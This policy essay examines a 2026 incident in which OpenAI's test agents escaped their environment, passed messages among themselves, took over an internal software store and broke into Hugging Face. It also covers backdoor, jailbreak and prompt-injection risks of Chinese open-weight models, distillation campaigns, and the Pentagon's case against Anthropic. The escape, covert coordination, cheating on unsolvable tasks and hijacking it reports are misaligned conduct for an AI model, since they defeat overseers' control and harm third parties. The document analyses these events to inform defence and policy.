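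There is also some evidence that safeguards would have restrained the attacking models. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models break into systems they were not asked to attack. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and designed the test knowing what had gone wrong.

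OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders less restricted access to its models. Such an arrangement could have prevented the refusals had it been in place before July. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Depending on its terms, a ban could have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used. This supports the argument that open weights are valuable to defenders, but it provides little evidence about how much they help attackers.

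### When one attack leads to another

Hugging Face's place in the supply chain raises a serious objection to treating each kind of attack separately. Suppose an intruder takes over a model-sharing site and replaces a popular model with a backdoored copy, which thousands of companies download. Some of them let the model run commands, so the intruder can use the backdoor to get into their networks. The infrastructure attack has then led to weight tampering, which has led to more infrastructure attacks. If a government made one agency responsible for securing servers and another for securing models, it might fail to stop either kind of attack.

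The agents did something similar on a small scale inside OpenAI. OpenAI's research computers got their software through an internal store that kept copies of outside packages. The agents got this store to save their own software image under a trusted image's name, so any computer that requested the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no sign that another job had used it. The image contained software, not model weights, but a substituted model could spread the same way.

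The objection is right that attacks combine, and anyone defending a model-sharing site should plan for it. But what it describes is a chain of different attacks, and each link has its own evidence and its own defense:

| Link | Evidence that it happened | Who can break the chain, and how |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder enters the site | Server logs, stolen credentials in use | The site, by fixing flaws and limiting permissions |
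| The intruder replaces a model | Hashes that no longer match | The site or the publisher, by comparing and restoring files |
| A company installs the altered model | A missing or wrong signature | The company, by checking before use |
| The backdoor activates | Unexpected actions or answers | The company, by limiting what the model can do |

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure, but Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered any models. Someone who treated infrastructure attacks and model tampering as the same thing could wrongly conclude that every model on the site was now suspect. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the break-in because Hugging Face found no tampering. A company that checked the publisher's signature would reject an altered model even if an intruder controlled the whole site.

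The objection is stronger against dividing up the people who respond. In May, agents in OpenAI training runs began leaving messages for one another on the internal software store, and one OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised against stopping it. By July 5, agents had taken over the store as administrators and overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI shut down the compromised store, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

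OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Staff who treated the problem as a server fault could repair the server, but the same models would keep looking for another way out. Companies can use separate remedies for servers and models, but they still need someone who sees the whole sequence of events. OpenAI is now centralizing its incident response.

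### Prosecutors, legislators and the California suit

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. The comparison is imperfect because Morris deliberately released his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its models to stay inside a test. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

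In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and named the incident as an example of AI escaping human control. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. It fits the incident poorly, because OpenAI could already stop its tests and did so soon after it understood the alert of July 19. Before then, it did not know that it needed to. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also notes that the bill's duty to report incidents applies only outside "structured testing", and this incident began during such testing. The bill's draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had commented publicly.

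Fifteen states have demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office writes in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the company "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not released the prototype to the public and says it never planned to. The difference matters because a rule requiring companies to test models before release would not have prevented an accident during such a test.

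California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. The suit has two legal bases:

- California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models.
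- The state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger the public and critical infrastructure.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to change those practices and give up any profits from them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

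The gap between 80 and 27 could support the claim that OpenAI misled people, depending on what OpenAI had told them. The gap is not a count of break-ins at other companies, and OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion. For the nuisance claim, the early warnings are probably the best evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. The state still has to connect a break-in at one company to a right that the public shares, and much of its argument concerns what such models might do next.

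OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said the steps OpenAI has taken since include publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person misled as a violation, and a million people were misled, they would owe $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more than either penalty.

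### Remedies that fit this incident

The most direct remedy was better isolation. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access from the test environment but relied heavily on the software store, which had its own outside connection. OpenAI blocked the flaws it found in early July, but the agents found another that nobody knew about. A second, independent barrier might have held when the first failed. OpenAI has since removed the store from that research environment and initially cut off all outgoing connections there. It accepts that the stricter controls slow its research. Dubach argues that any test that could cause an incident at another organization needs the same security as a live product, which seems right when companies deliberately switch off a model's safeguards for a test.

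OpenAI could also have prevented the intrusion, at least for a time, by keeping the tests suspended after July 5 until it understood what the agents were doing. This would have required only a rule that a test ends when an agent takes over part of the company's network, and no new technology.

OpenAI's usual filters would have flagged the hacking that the test was meant to measure, so OpenAI could not simply have left them on. A monitor can instead look for attempts to leave the test environment. OpenAI ran one of its existing review systems on records of the incident. In this system, a second model checks risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

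The test gave the agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Removing them would probably have reduced the cheating, but a developer can't easily tell an impossible task from one that a better model could solve. The purpose of the test is to find out what better models can do.

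Hugging Face could have made its own systems harder to enter and limited what the models reached, although it could not have kept them inside OpenAI's test environment. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes passages from the company's own timeline that describe the weaknesses as familiar ones a capable human could have exploited. They included long-lived credentials and overly broad access. noze singles out one shared account that had administrator rights over several clusters because of a configuration error. Several of Hugging Face's security tools also detected signs of the attack, but nobody connected them in time. Serious alerts now reach the company's staff within minutes, including at weekends.

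Several popular "AI security" measures would have made no difference to the break-in. Encrypting the prototype's weights to prevent theft would not have stopped the model from acting while OpenAI was running it. Signing Hugging Face's models would not have protected its servers or keys.

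## The dispute over Chinese AI models

GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in, comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company on a US government list that restricts American exports to it. Many American politicians call Chinese models a security risk, and they may mean any of five things:

| Claim | Who would suffer | Does running the model on your own servers help? |
|---|---|---|
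| Users' data reaches servers in China | People who use a Chinese company's app or paid service | Yes, in most cases |
| The weights hide backdoors | Anyone who relies on the model's answers or actions | No |
| The models are easy to jailbreak or hijack | Companies that build products on them, and their customers | Only if you add filters and limits |
| The models help attackers without resistance | The attackers' targets, whatever models they use themselves | No |
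| Their makers distilled them from American models | American developers | No |

### Data sent to servers in China

The evidence is strongest for the claim about data, when that claim is limited to Chinese apps and hosted services. DeepSeek's own servers are in China, and a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that people can send data there unknowingly. If an American startup builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's paid service, each request includes pieces of the startup's code, and a single request to the V3 model can hold up to 100,000 words.

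South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a company in China affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The finding is good evidence of careless or improper handling, but it does not establish that Chinese intelligence read the prompts. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also worded its concerns cautiously when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products in 2026. According to *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, the order warned that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" and that the data "could" produce intelligence.

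Beijing's legal power to demand data from those servers is reason enough for a government to keep its documents off them, even without proof of spying, which it would rarely get. The database that DeepSeek left open in January 2025 posed a different risk, because anyone could have read it.

The remedy is to keep sensitive text away from the service by blocking the service on work devices and finding out which other products send text to it. Fedasiuk suggests that the Federal Trade Commission make AI companies disclose where they process and store users' data, though he admits that many customers who care mainly about price would ignore a disclosure. He also wants the Commerce Department to stop federal contractors from using models that process data on servers in hostile countries. Both rules depend on where the data goes, so neither would affect a downloaded model running in the United States.

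### Can a self-hosted model send data home?

Companies that download Chinese weights often say that a model on their own machines cannot send anything to Beijing. That claim is relevant to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. Two House committees wrote to Airbnb in April 2026 about what using these models meant for its customers' data, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*. The committees later reported that Airbnb runs its customized versions on a US-based provider's infrastructure. One of these versions is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

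The companies are right about a model that only returns text, because the weights cannot open a network connection. A company using such a model still has to make sure that the download didn't include a hostile script and that its chat page doesn't automatically load images named in a reply. If it does, a reply could include an image address containing a customer's details, and the customer's browser would send those details out when it requested the image. The hosting provider can also read the conversations, and an intruder there might be able to as well.

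The argument is weaker for an agent that can browse the web or run commands, because it can send data out. A developer could in principle train it to do so only under certain conditions. CertiK's altered Qwen model, which opened a program on one type of computer but not another, suggests how an auditor might miss this. But CertiK planted that behavior itself, and nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer released a model that secretly sends data back to the developer.

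A more likely danger is that an outsider, who could be a criminal in any country, hijacks the agent with a planted instruction. In a simulated office, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, got agents running on DeepSeek's models to send out login credentials this way.

Limits on the agent's access to the network and data work in both cases, as they do against any prompt injection. They are fairly easy to set for a support assistant that needs only a booking system, but harder for a coding agent that downloads packages and reads documentation, because it could send data out through any approved site that accepts uploads.

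### The case for hidden backdoors

Researchers have shown that a model's weights can contain backdoors that are hard to find. This is a legitimate reason for caution about any developer one doesn't trust, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba has planted one.

The nearest thing to evidence of sabotage came from the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025. It found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time for neutral requests, and about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that this was sabotage, and thought it might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. A saboteur would probably also want a larger effect that didn't depend on the victim mentioning Tibet. Whatever the cause, a Tibetan organization would have to check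 the code for flaws.

The DHS order says that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are a good reason to delete the app. But the app is a separate program, so an agency can run R1 on its own servers without it, and the research provides no evidence about the weights.

Fedasiuk makes a similar mistake, though his article otherwise carefully separates different dangers. He sorts the risks of Chinese models into poisoned supply chains, intelligence collection, help for malicious actors, and economic displacement, and proposes separate remedies for each. On poisoning, he begins with the study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. He then calls the problem "well-established" and cites Protect AI's count of 352,000 suspicious files on Hugging Face.

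That count mostly covers files that can run code, not weights, and it includes models from all over the world, so it can't show whether Chinese models have more backdoors than others. Fedasiuk's next example, the poisoned chat templates that Pillar demonstrated, is more relevant because a template can change a model's answers. But an attacker could also poison the template in a file of Meta's Llama. Fedasiuk himself introduces the difficulty of checking AI supply chains as a problem with the technology, not with China.

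He suggests requiring sites like Hugging Face to record where models came from and scan them for known signs of poisoning, and certifying weights that pass a standard test. These measures could catch impostors and some malicious files, but they would probably miss a backdoor that Alibaba had trained into Qwen itself, because the records would be in order and the file would be genuine. An army might reasonably refuse to put a rival state's model in a weapon, since no test can reliably rule out a backdoor. That refusal would rest on a judgment about the developer's motives and the harm it could do, and would hold even if nobody ever found a backdoor.

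### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The evidence that some Chinese models are easy to manipulate is much stronger. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its updated version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including some private tests of its own, and downloaded DeepSeek's weights to run them on its own servers.

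The evaluators tested whether an agent doing an ordinary job would follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using the leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent out credentials and phishing emails, and downloaded and ran malware.

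In a separate test, the evaluators made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

Both results matter to a company planning to let R1-0528 read its email. The 94% figure applies only to harmful requests that someone had deliberately disguised, not to all harmful requests. The tests also didn't cover DeepSeek's servers, so the numbers would be the same if DeepSeek added strong filters to its hosted service or an intruder stole its whole database. The results aren't evidence of a backdoor either, because these were ordinary attacks that needed no secret trigger.

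Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His claim goes well beyond what a test of three models from one company can show. Some of the findings concerned price and political slant rather than security. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Political slant is a good reason not to use a model to write news summaries, but it doesn't make the model easier to hack.

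A company that wants to use such a model can train it further to resist attacks, put filters around it and restrict what it can do. It can also choose a more robust model, which isn't necessarily American.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese open-weight model could do much better. The evaluators chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each combination of four harmful tasks and three hiding places: an email, a calendar entry and a document. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Against an automated attacker that kept developing new attempts, it held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. That second test used only one harmful task and one hiding place.

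The evaluators also made 30 obviously malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit when the evaluators didn't mention a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

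GLM-5.2 is therefore hard to turn against its user, but it will help its user attack someone else. A single security score can't show both. A company choosing an email assistant should care most about hijacking, while a government worried about hackers should care more about whether the model will help with exploits. Hugging Face's investigators had to analyze real attack commands, so a model that didn't refuse was more useful to them.

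CAISI tested the American models in these comparisons with the filters their customers get. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can easily obtain, but it understates how safe a Chinese model could be if a careful company added its own filters. CAISI also did not test any model with its refusals trained away, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

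Later that month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of exploit development, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not produce an exploit that let it run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable American models did so in an average of 20 tasks, with their outer filters switched off for the test.

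The evaluators also had the models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of its 10 attempts. The simulated network had known weaknesses and nobody defending it, so the results suggest more danger to small, badly protected companies than to well-defended ones. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

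### What attackers gain

By September the gap had narrowed, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, one of the two committees that wrote to Airbnb. An American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. As released, the Z.ai model refused about 95% of harmful requests. Removing its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%, Bot Mutiny writes.

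The committee also cites a real case in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Nothing in this account suggests that the banks used a Chinese model, and a bank that banned every Chinese model from its offices would have been no safer from this attacker. It is also unclear whether the attacker needed DeepSeek, since other models might have worked.

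Fedasiuk wants the Commerce Department to set minimum scores on safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks, for any model offered through American cloud companies. He expects this to exclude many Chinese models. The minimums would give companies that rent models some assurance and keep American computers from serving the most permissive ones to anyone with a credit card.

Scores on jailbreak tests are a poor measure of how much a model helps hackers. GLM-5.2 might well pass such a test on malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to work on an exploit when evaluators didn't state a malicious purpose. Attackers can also download the model, remove its refusals, and run it on rented machines abroad. American regulators can't make Z.ai hold back a model, so defenders have to rely mostly on fixing vulnerable software quickly. Assessing new models promptly helps them estimate roughly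 how much time they have.

### The distillation allegations

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

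The most detailed public accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory published in September 2026 by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the advisory, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and have made distillation the core of their development strategy.

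To get around limits on access from China, the companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They wanted the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, because a record of how a model solved a problem is more useful for training than the solution alone. MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

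Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. None of the four Claude models on the list was available when DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the public had access to Fable 5 for fewer than 20 days before K3's release on July 16. This is possible, since a developer can add such data late in training, but it limits how much of K3's ability could have come from Fable 5. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and use without an account.

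These problems are a reason not to treat every entry as established, but they don't refute the main accusation, which the agencies may be able to support with evidence they can't publish.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier, narrower version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but they acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had trained on web pages, which would have included some text written by other companies' AI. If true, this would explain some resemblance between the models, but it doesn't address the agencies' later claims about proxies and organized campaigns.

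Distillation produces a different model, with its own weights and often its own architecture, that imitates Claude on the kinds of questions the distiller asked. Even if all the allegations are true, this is not weight theft, which would give the thief Claude itself. It is also not weight tampering, because Claude's weights do not change and its other customers get the same answers as before.

Five billion tokens of text take up about 20 gigabytes, or 2% of the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. More importantly, the text leaves through the same channel as replies to paying customers. A company could encrypt its weights, limit all other outgoing data and require two people to approve every access without reducing what it loses to distillation.

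The remedies must address accounts and usage. The agencies advise American developers to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and for personal subscriptions with more traffic than one person could produce. They also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, because each may see only a small part of a campaign.

Their third recommendation, that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, is riskier. The changes would make the responses less useful for training another model. But if the developer suspected the wrong customer, perhaps a university running a large experiment, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic dropped a hidden restriction on Fable 5 after deciding that concealment was the wrong tradeoff.

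Distillation matters a great deal to American developers because it may let competitors cheaply imitate research that the developers paid for. It could also affect safety indirectly, because a distiller can collect useful answers and leave out the refusals. But it doesn't make Airbnb's support system easier to break into. A politician who cites distillation as a reason for companies to stop using Qwen is making an argument about fair competition and should present it that way.

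### The House report of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on their investigation of Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report presents the three companies as examples of a wider trend. The part that Bot Mutiny reviewed does not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

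It is hard to know which model a product contains. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house model, on a Moonshot model, but the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. DoorDash said it had deployed 25 Chinese model families with computing costs of at least $5,000 each. Because the weights are free, there may be no contract or payment to reveal that a company uses them.

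The report's fifth finding is the most directly about security. It combines two claims, that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable and that the models can behave in ways ordinary tests may miss. The evidence for growing capability is that Z.ai's newest model can build exploits, which is a danger to everyone, whether or not they use it. For hidden behavior, the report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which is a danger to people who use the models. Neither piece of evidence supports the conclusion that DoorDash puts its customers at risk by using a model that is good at hacking, though someone reading the two together could easily draw it.

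The committee chairmen compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks the models could be a bigger problem, because companies can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from.

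The comparison with network equipment shows the risk of depending on a supplier. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that relies on getting the next version could lose access or have to negotiate new terms. But a network carrier needs its supplier for repairs and updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

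The 12 recommendations separate the problems better than the fifth finding does. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- **A provenance standard and an AI bill of materials.** These would record where a model came from and which models a product contains. Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot, though they would not have learned whether its model was safe.
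- **Systematic evaluation of Chinese models.** This is the best answer to weaknesses such as hijacking, especially if the government tests American open-weight models in the same way.
- **Bars on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.** These make most sense as protection against backdoors, in places where a single failure could be disastrous and no test is reliable enough.
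- **An American open-weight initiative.** This would reduce dependence by giving companies an alternative at a similar price.

The report also recommends penalizing "illicit extraction", which includes distillation. The infrastructure rule might reasonably apply to a power company. Airbnb's support assistant would not obviously fall under either bar, even though it helped prompt the investigation.

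### Bans on apps, devices, purchases and weights

Several restrictions on Chinese AI are already in force, but they cover governments much more than private companies.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek on government computers | Imposed |
| Virginia, Texas and New York | State-level bans | Imposed |
| US law of December 2025 | DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems | In force |
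| DHS order of 2026 | DeepSeek products in federal civilian agencies | In force |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Use on federal employees' government devices | Proposed |
| No Adversarial AI Act | All models from hostile countries in federal IT systems | Proposed |
| House committees' bars | Chinese models in federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure | Recommended |

An app ban limits the transfer of data to China by stopping people from installing or using the app. South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about two months in 2025, until the company changed how it handled personal data. A ban on government devices does the same for a smaller group, but employees can still paste documents into the app on their own phones, so agencies also need rules about the documents. Neither ban affects people who run the model's weights elsewhere.

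The DHS order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on its technology, and to remove any they already have. It does not bind private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026), but it may affect companies that sell to the government. Under an earlier order based on the same law, contractors signing new contracts could not supply the banned company's products to the agencies it covered (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

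The order fits DeepSeek's app and hosted service well. It is harder to justify for an American product that runs an adapted R1 on American servers, because that arrangement sends no data to DeepSeek. CAISI's hijacking results would be a better reason to exclude such a product than the suggestion of malware, although an agency could also test the product itself. The order also covers only one company. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are subject to the same Chinese intelligence law, and an agency worried about that law has as much reason to avoid their hosted services.

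Agencies with a compelling reason can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue. The order is dated July 24, but the government did not publish it until October 20. If the 60 days ran from July 24, the deadline passed four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny reports that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days. China's foreign ministry objected that the US was defining national security too broadly and politicizing trade.

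The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the federal ban to every model from a hostile country. It had apparently not passed by October, when its sponsor, Representative John Moolenaar, described what it would do "if passed" in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, which he chairs. A gentler bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

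No US law in force forbids private companies or individuals to download Chinese weights. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on imports of AI technology from China in January 2025, but his bill has not become law. Fedasiuk argues that a general ban would be impossible to enforce, because dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. It could also cover thousands of derivative models built by developers with no connection to the Chinese state.

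The strongest reply is that a ban could reduce the number of people exposed to a backdoor, if there is one, without stopping everyone. Airbnb and DoorDash have lawyers and would probably obey. But criminals are the most likely to ignore a ban, so it would do little about hacking. It also wouldn't undo distillation, and it isn't needed to keep data out of China when a company runs the model itself. The main benefit would be protection against a backdoor that nobody has found, and the drawbacks would include losing the kind of model that Hugging Face relied on in July.

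## The Pentagon's supply-chain case against Anthropic

Distrust of a model's supplier extends beyond Chinese companies. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled the American developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved to exclude its Claude models from military systems. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Officials warned that the company might sabotage its own product, but they produced no evidence that it had.

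### Two limits and two lawsuits

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

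In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree, but the company refused.

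On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers national security systems and concerns what "an adversary" might do to them. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the 2018 act that DHS also used against DeepSeek, and concerns what "any person" might do. Anthropic sued in California and also in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to that court.

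Lin set aside the § 3252 designation on August 27, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one on September 25. The § 4713 exclusion therefore remains in force, and it applies to both the Pentagon and contractors who use Claude in their work for it.

### What it means to "manipulate" a product

As the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out, § 4713 defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The purpose must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works or is used. A backdoor is plainly an unwanted function, but "manipulate" is harder to interpret.

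Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read it neutrally, as roughly to arrange or control something skillfully. He concluded that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from an industry group that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority found this ample support for the Pentagon's decision.

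Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a product. At the hearing in May, she had said, "I don't see any evidence of maliciousness" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

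The text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Both choices favor Katsas. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and a general term at the end of a list usually covers things of the same kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

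Under the neutral reading, nearly any AI supplier could meet the definition, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and training is a skillful way of controlling what a product does. A supplier would then have to rely on the separate requirement that exclusion be necessary for national security, and judges tend to defer to the Pentagon on that question.

### A hidden change, a contract term and a refusal

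The case joins three things that the four sorting questions separate:

| | Hidden change to the model | Contractual limit on use | Refusal trained into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the supplier needs | Control of training or of the delivered files | None | Control of training |
| What changes | The weights, secretly | Nothing in the model | The weights, openly and before delivery |
| Does it persist in a clean copy on clean servers? | No, if an earlier untouched version exists | There is no technical fault | Yes |
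| Who can repair it | The buyer, by restoring that version | Both sides, by renegotiating | The supplier, by retraining |

Only the hidden change is weight tampering. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, stressed this danger in the four-page memo behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

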